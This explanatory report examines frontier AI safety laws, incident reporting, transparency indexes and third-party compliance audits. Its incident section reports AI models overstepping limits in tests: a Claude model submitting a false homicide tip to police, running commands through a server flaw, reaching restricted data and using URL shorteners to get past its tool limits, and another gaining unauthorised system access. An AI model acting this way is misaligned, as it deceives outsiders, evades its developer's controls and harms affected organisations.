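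Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

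| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations, unless they have a waiver |
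| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
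| Deadline for publishing | Transparency report by release; framework changes within 30 days | The same | The same | No fixed date for the public; full model report to officials by market launch |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
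| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. One page had a police tip form, where the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the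 website contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

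Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

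None of the rules in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Only one of the American laws, SB 53, was in force, and it doesn't require developers to report incidents with models below its compute threshold. Outsiders don't know whether Haiku 4.5 passes that threshold. Even if it does, the tip fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because it injured nobody, involved no access to the weights, and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. The URL-shortening comes a little closer because it got around Anthropic's own controls, but it would count only if the model had used deception and the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

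New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the answer there would be the same after January. The European Code's reporting duty depends on serious harm, and a tip that landed in a spam folder doesn't qualify. Running commands on someone else's server might qualify if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, in which case Anthropic would have had five days to report it. But the company makes that judgement first, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

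A shorter deadline might not have helped either, because the American deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident and the European ones when it becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one. Anthropic came across the relevant transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious.

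Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, apparently without being legally required to. The complaint from Philadelphia is still fair, because a police department can't warn its detectives about a tip it doesn't know is false. The reporting rules above mostly require developers to tell officials who oversee AI, not the people whose systems a model has interfered with. It would be reasonable to also require developers to tell the owner of any outside system within a few days of discovering that a model has tampered with it or sent it false information.

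The usual objection to a broader duty is that officials would miss serious reports among the trivial ones, and 9.2 million flagged transcripts suggest how large the volume could be. That risk justifies a high threshold for urgent reports to the state, but not a failure to inform the affected organisation. Companies could send officials the less serious cases in a periodic log.

### Companies writing their own standard

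SB 53 makes large developers keep promises they write themselves. ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law therefore sets no minimum. A company could announce, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It could abandon a promise by publishing a new framework. If it found that a model already on the market posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself would not require it to reduce that risk. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

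ARI is right about the text, but a company still has some reason to keep its promises, since it must publicly justify abandoning one. The law may also encourage vagueness. A court can hardly tell when a company has broken a vague promise, so the company's lawyers have a reason to remove detail. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal obligations may be an example of this, or just a convenient way to handle several similar laws at once.

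Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend leaving the choice to companies for now because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. SB 53 has companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Some of the group are close to the subject, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

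ARI complains that SB 53 sets no minimum standards and has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. There is a good case for leaving out minimum standards, because tests for dangerous capabilities date quickly and bad legal standards can be difficult to remove. The lack of compliance checks is harder to justify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports without giving it the power to inspect a developer's records. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so to catch only fairly egregious violations.

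The defence also depends on the evidence reaching lawmakers. Legislators would want to know about the Claude incidents, but seem to have learned of them only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions of which models and developers are covered, but the law does not require it to review what counts as a critical safety incident.

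## What can be checked from public documents alone

In a desk review, an outsider reads a developer's safety framework, system cards and risk reports, along with news coverage and anything outside testers have released, and looks for places where the company's conduct departs from its promises. A desk review is inexpensive and requires no power to inspect the company, and the company can't refuse it.

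The reviewer starts by splitting the framework into separate promises, since one sentence often contains several. The next step is to look for published evidence on each promise and mark it as met, unmet or impossible to tell. Three promises about Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, might come out like this:

| Promise | Published evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test Heron for biological risk before release | The system card, published on release day, gives a score of 41% | Met, if the card is accurate |
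| Have an outside laboratory attack the filters before release | The laboratory writes that it received Heron a week after release | Unmet |
| Protect the model weights against criminal groups | One sentence saying that security met the company's standard | Impossible to tell |

A lack of published information about security is not evidence that the security is bad, so it would be unfair to mark the promise about the weights as unmet, though marking it as met would be too generous.

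The reviewer then compares each version of the framework with the one before, preferably using saved copies in case the company replaces the page. Desk review works best for this comparison because it requires no evidence beyond the text. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

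### The scoring projects

Several groups do this kind of work for many companies at once. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The indicators cover what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release, so many of them have little to do with severe risks.

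The researchers, from Stanford and other American universities, asked each company to submit a report on its practices. Seven did, and the researchers collected the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked each item. Companies could clarify their practices and disclose more during the process. One of the lead researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team finalised the scores.

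The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The biggest developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that tied for last place. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

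The Future of Life Institute's index deals more directly with preparedness. Its July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

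| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
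| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Small changes in these grades may mean very little. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and the panel gained a member, which might account for OpenAI's drop from C+ to C. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. Some indicators also measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey. They also get credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be controlled, though a company could reject that call and still be well prepared.

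The two indexes can rate the same company very differently. DeepSeek is in the middle group for transparency, with Anthropic and OpenAI, but fails the safety index. The two results are consistent, because a company can publish a lot about how it built a model but almost nothing about how it would handle a dangerous one.

Trackers of the 2024 Seoul commitments disagree for a similar reason. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, assessed the signatories in February 2025 and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Yet a month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page included Meta and xAI among the 12 companies with published policies, although xAI's was only a draft. METR listed the companies that had a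 policy, while the Midas Project checked whether each policy contained what the company had promised. The Midas results do not seem to have been updated since, but the July 2026 safety index includes the Seoul commitments among its indicators.

### What a complete test report contains

Wan and colleagues found that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting.

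So many criteria are useful because a score like Heron's 41% on laboratory troubleshooting is hard to interpret without them. A reader needs to know what threat the test represents, who wrote the questions and how the company graded the answers. The reader also needs to know which version of Heron was tested, whether its filters were on, and how hard the staff tried to draw out its full ability. The specialists' score of 60% means little unless the company says how many there were and what they specialised in. Ideally, the company would also have written down before the test what score would change its mind about releasing Heron.

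OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives some of this detail. It reports that a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures had 108 questions and compared OpenAI's models with 19 scientists, who had a median score of 42%. All the scientists had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The system card also describes a sensible scoring rule that readers could not have inferred from a score alone. When deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so a model can't look harmless by declining the questions.

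Even an excellent report may not let outsiders repeat a test. OpenAI has not published the questions for another of its biology tests, which helps keep the answers out of models' training data. Developers can share such material privately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several already give many details to selected organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

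### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The same system card led to the first prominent allegation that a company had broken California's SB 53 by departing from its own safety framework. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this threshold but couldn't rule it out. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

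The complaint is based only on a reading of two documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards the company requires at each threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, these include strong safeguards against misalignment for any "large-scale internal deployment", because a model skilled at hacking might be able to defeat the company's own controls. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

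From these two documents alone, OpenAI appears not to have kept its promise. OpenAI replied that the promise did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework's cybersecurity entry mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards.

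OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't act alone for long is much less likely to sabotage the company. But the Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the text was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

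Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. It also admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores in the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

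The card contains evidence for both sides. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. An outsider should probably mark this "impossible to tell", and it isn't obvious that OpenAI could judge it much better.

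The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint since. The office has announced an investigation of OpenAI, but Mission Local says it concerns the company's hack in July.

Since May, OpenAI's framework under California law has been its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A watchdog that finds a similar discrepancy now would probably have to show that OpenAI had violated this newer document.

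### Where desk review stops

Companies can do better in a desk review by writing good documents. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers. That effort may be weak evidence of whether a company's filters work.

Candour can count against a company. The Midas Project had a case only because OpenAI had published a fairly detailed framework and then admitted that its monitoring was weak. In the same system card, OpenAI disclosed that testers had found six ways to consistently bypass one of its cybersecurity filters. A developer that tested or published less would have given its critics less evidence. Reviewers can reduce this problem by penalising non-disclosure at least as heavily as bad news, as the transparency index does by awarding points for disclosure.

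Omissions are harder to check. For example, the institute's panel could not have considered the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic itself discovered it only in August, after the index came out.

A company may also know about an incident and have no duty to publish it. OpenAI's July hack fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies also rarely publish what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the Future of Life Institute could not assess this part of their preparedness.

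Desk reviewers can catch a false statement if another public document contradicts it, as the laboratory's account did in the example of Heron. Without such a document, they can't tell a false statement from a true one. The institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. If Heron had really scored 61%, slightly better than the specialists, a system card giving the figure as 41% could still satisfy every item on a reporting checklist. To find the error, a reviewer would need access to the test logs or to the version of Heron that was tested.

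## How an auditor checks a developer against its own safety framework

In a compliance review, an outside auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and can see some of the internal records that a desk reviewer lacks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised to commission such reviews, and Illinois will require them from 2028. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited and there are no standardised external audits.

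### Planning the review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the first practical guide to checking a developer against its own safety framework. It sets out six choices to make before the review starts.

A company first has to choose an auditor. The candidates include the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, specialist AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The Big Four have long experience with compliance work and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can protect what they find. This may make staff more candid, but it could also help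 a company hide a bad result. Two firms can also work together, for example if an accounting firm subcontracts an evaluation firm, but this costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

The auditor then needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company means to govern itself.
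- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether it has set up the processes it promised.
- Operational sources show what staff do day to day. They include interviews, message threads and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish.
- Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

Each extra tier makes the findings more reliable but increases the risk of a leak.

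An auditor can judge compliance in three ways. The first is to grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to have the company translate its promises into controls, which are specific measures that the auditor can mark as present or absent. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The third is to grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. A company at the bottom level for forecasting dangerous capabilities does little or no forecasting, while one at the top consistently matches the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think grading maturity probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one pass mark.

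After a review, the company can publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned fixes. It can carry on regardless of the findings, or delay actions such as releases until it has fixed the key problems or all of them. It can commission reviews when it likes, at regular intervals, or after events such as a release or a serious incident. Staff may behave better when they know a review is coming, which is a weakness of annual reviews but an advantage of reviews tied to releases, when care matters most.

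| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Judging compliance | Grade the promises as written | A few controls for key promises | A full set of controls |
| Publication | A statement that the review took place | The overall result; a summary for governments and major customers | A summary; detailed results for governments and major customers |
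| Response to failures | No delays | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would be almost useless to the public. An accounting firm would read the board minutes, and the company would announce that a review had happened, but it would not have to disclose the result, change anything or commission another review. Homewood and colleagues concede that structural sources alone provide limited assurance. The review described in the middle column would be a much better starting point, and they think leading developers could manage it in a first review.

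### From a promise to a finding

Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework not to release the model until it passes a test for biological risk. *Chapter 7* of an older edition of the US government's auditing standards describes audit objectives as questions that auditors answer by comparing evidence with criteria. Here, the auditor would ask whether the company released any version of Heron that had not passed the test.

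The auditor has to define "release", "pass" and "Heron" before looking at any records. The criterion might be that before anyone outside the company could use a version of Heron, staff had tested that exact version and it had scored below 50%. A low score is a pass because the test measures a dangerous ability.

The auditor then asks for a list of every version that outsiders could use during 2027, the time of first access, the test logs, the pass mark as it stood before each test, and the name of whoever approved the release. Server logs are a safer source for dates than a test report, which someone could have written later. Suppose the logs show that staff tested version 1.2 on 3 March, when it scored 41%, but that the company released version 1.3 on 10 March without testing it.

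The auditor would then separately interview the engineer who ran the test and the manager who approved the release. To prepare, the auditor could use the method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and uses it to write interview questions for each role. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, so nobody yet knows how well it would work at a frontier developer. But an auditor who knows whose job it was to stop a release can ask that person why it went ahead. Suppose the manager explains that version 1.3 only corrected the formatting of answers, so nobody thought it needed a new test.

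The finding could read:

> "The framework required a passing test of each version before release. The company did not comply, because it released version 1.3 on 10 March without testing it. Staff assumed that a small change did not need a new test, and the release form had no field for a version number. When staff tested version 1.3 on 2 June, it scored 43%."

Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* explains that a traditional finding compares what should have happened with what did happen and gives the actual or potential consequences. This one also gives the cause, so the company can see what to fix. The verdict is fair even though version 1.3 would have passed, because the company had promised to test first and nobody knew the test score for 12 weeks.

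The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, for instance by producing a test log that the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, as long as the company gains no undue influence over the conclusions.

### Vague wording and rewritten rules

Promises in real safety frameworks are often vague. In a 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise it would keep whether or not it consulted anyone. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives similar wording as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. Homewood and colleagues recommend that developers replace such clauses with specific conditions that trigger a consultation.

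When a promise depends on a word like "sufficient" or "large-scale", the auditor can look for internal documents that settled its meaning before the decision. This might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI said it had meant to require certain safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. An auditor could have asked for drafts or emails showing that staff already read the rule that way. Such documents would suggest that the rule was badly drafted, but OpenAI's reading would deserve much less weight if it first appeared as the release approached.

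Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing its framework, also interprets it. Somebody inside the company has to do this, but the auditor should see a dated record of the interpretations and be free to reject them. If nothing settles what a promise means, the auditor should mark it "impossible to tell", as a desk reviewer would, and publish a list of such promises. Otherwise a company can improve its results by writing more promises that are too vague to check.

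Some promises are precise but depend on a judgement by the company. For example, Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly. An auditor can count the days from that determination. To say whether Anthropic should have made it sooner, the auditor would have to assess the quality of the company's judgement, and Anthropic limits its roughly annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

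A framework may also change during the period under review. Anthropic had six versions in force at different times between January and July 2026. The fairest approach is to judge each action by the version in force on that day. Until 8 July, Anthropic had to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular security clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. Sharing a report with only 300 employees would almost certainly have been a breach in June but not in August.

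The auditor should also report changes to the framework, since a company can stop breaking a rule by relaxing it. When Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, the deadline was three months. Anthropic then extended it to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It listed four shortfalls in its review and changed or clarified its policy in response to three. Those may all have been good decisions, but an auditor who applied only the new text would have missed the late tests. It would also help to know when staff first proposed each change, because a company deserves more suspicion if it relaxes a deadline after realising the work will be late.

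Finally, the auditor and the company have to agree on which document the audit covers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements. The compliance framework also covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are not among the risk thresholds in the voluntary policy. A review that found no violations of the voluntary policy would therefore provide very little evidence about whether Anthropic had kept its commitments on cyber offence.

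### How many decisions to check

A developer might make 40 release decisions in a year, counting updates and internal deployments. Checking all of them thoroughly takes time, so an auditor may check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items.

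Suppose 2 of the 40 decisions broke the rules, and the auditor picks 10 at random. The chance that the first bad decision falls outside the sample is 30 in 40. If it does, 39 other decisions remain, of which 29 are outside the sample, so the chance of missing the second is 29 in 39. Multiplying these gives 56%. For a sample of n decisions:

> Chance of missing both = (40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39

More generally, if k of N decisions are breaches and an auditor checks n of the N at random, the chance of missing every breach is C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

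This assumes that the auditor has a complete list. If the company leaves a bad decision off it, whether deliberately or because nobody recorded it, the results get much worse:

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding no breach, both bad decisions listed | One listed, one hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 74% | 100% |
| 20 | 24% | 49% | 100% |
| 30 | 6% | 23% | 100% |
| Every listed decision | 0% | 0% | 100% |

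A bigger sample cannot help in the last column, because the formula only works if the auditor could have picked any of the 40. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires every item to have a chance of selection for this reason. In an accounting example from an older PCAOB standard, confirming the debts a company has recorded as owed to it won't reveal the ones it left out. According to the same standard, an auditor can examine every document and still fail to recognise the problem in one of them. An accountant might well see two test reports for Heron and not notice that they describe different versions.

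To find decisions missing from the company's list, the auditor has to start from other records. Server logs show which versions of a model answered requests, and each version should match a recorded decision. Staff complaints are another good starting point. Anthropic, for example, gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate.

With only 40 decisions, there is also a good argument for checking them all. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, lists this as an alternative to sampling, along with selecting specific items. An auditor might examine every major release and sample the minor updates. Sampling is more useful for records that number in the thousands, such as alerts from monitoring systems. The sample should ideally cover the whole period under audit, since staff may have been more careful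 than usual in the month before the auditor arrived.

An auditor who finds one breach in a sample should usually check the remaining decisions, because the sample may have missed others. If two of 40 decisions are bad, a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of catching at least one but only a 56% chance of catching both. Under an archived PCAOB rule, auditors could leave an undocumented item unexamined if treating it as wrong would not change their conclusion. When one untested release is enough to break a promise, treating an undocumented release as untested would nearly always change the conclusion, so this exception would rarely apply.

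### Costs, leaks and box-ticking

A compliance review takes money, managers' time and the time of lawyers who supervise what the auditor sees. Some of this burden is the same however narrow the review, so it is hardest on small companies. A developer can reduce the burden by appointing one person to deal with the auditor and by running an internal review first. For the large developers that the American state laws cover, the burden is a fairly weak objection to a review.

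Leaks are a more serious problem, because an auditor may learn about a developer's security systems, training methods and release dates. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although it was not specifically about auditors. They recommend supervised reading rooms, a log of every file the auditor opens, and a division of work that limits what each person sees. Banks and cloud providers already let outsiders review their security. Much of the work also relies on material that is less sensitive than critics might expect. To check whether staff tested Heron before its release, an auditor needs versions, dates and scores, but not the model weights or detailed instructions for making a weapon.

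Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". This can happen because a developer's promises are vague or because its employees are reluctant to speak openly. Employees may fear retaliation, stand to gain financially from a release, or worry that telling an auditor about a known danger will create evidence for a lawsuit. Private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow should help, but probably won't persuade everyone to speak openly.

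Homewood and colleagues point to research in other fields suggesting that people do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Whether this holds at AI companies is unknown. A checklist audit can also be useful if it checks the right things, such as whether staff tested the exact version that the company released.

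### Obeying a weak framework

If Heron's developer had set the pass mark at 95% instead of 50%, almost any model would have passed, and the auditor would have had to report that the company had complied. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough for the risks.

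*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) attempts part of an adequacy review, grading 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier developers, unlike those industries, typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk. A company could therefore keep all its promises without anyone having decided what chance of a disaster is too high.

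The best argument for starting with compliance is that people can agree on the answer. Experts can settle whether the test came before the release even if they dispute how dangerous a score of 41% is. Technology industry groups called Illinois's audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. The lack of safety standards is a much weaker objection to a compliance review than to an adequacy review, because a compliance review uses the company's own framework as the standard.

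Compliance reviews could also reduce competitive pressure. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so credible evidence that a rival follows its own rules might make them less inclined to cut corners.

The objection to a compliance review is that it certifies too little, and that customers and politicians will take "passed its audit" to mean "safe". Like a desk review, it can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because a developer with 50 precise promises will probably break a few, while one with five vague promises may break none. The NYU center, which supports the Illinois law, wants other states to go further and set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

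Starting with compliance still seems right, because adequacy reviews and deeper audits will need the same records and many of the same skills. But the auditor should publish the rule next to the verdict, so that readers can see how much the company promised. A report that says only that Heron passed its biological-risk test sounds reassuring, even if the company promised very little because the test allows release at any score below 95%.

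## Levels of assurance and the access each requires

Readers of an audit report also need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. Suppose two auditors each report finding no evidence that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The first spent three weeks sending the model questions over the internet, while the second had a year's access to the training logs, a version of Heron without its filters and the staff who decide on releases. The second auditor was much more likely to find a problem if there was one.

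Some invented numbers show why this matters. A sceptical reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has the dangerous ability. If it does, the three-week auditor has a 60% chance of missing it and the year-long auditor a 10% chance. Neither ever raises a false alarm. If p is the reader's starting estimate and m is the chance of a miss, the chance that Heron is dangerous despite a clean verdict is:

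> p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

This comes to about 6% after the three-week audit and 1% after the year-long one. The short audit should reduce the reader's worry by less than half, and the long one should remove nearly all of it.

Nobody can calculate m for a real audit, so Brundage and colleagues offer four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a rougher guide, based on the auditor's time, access and methods. A level indicates how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are terrible. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and reasonable assurance corresponds to AAL-2.

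### From a few weeks to constant inspection

The levels differ partly in how much of a model the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. Gray-box access is anything in between, and might include the chain of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) or the logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word).

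| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Several versions through an interface, with filters on or off | Gray-box, without safeguards if needed; samples of logs and training data | White-box, to all models | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records of all computing |
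| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | As AAL-3, for several independent teams, plus inspections at short notice |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
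| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

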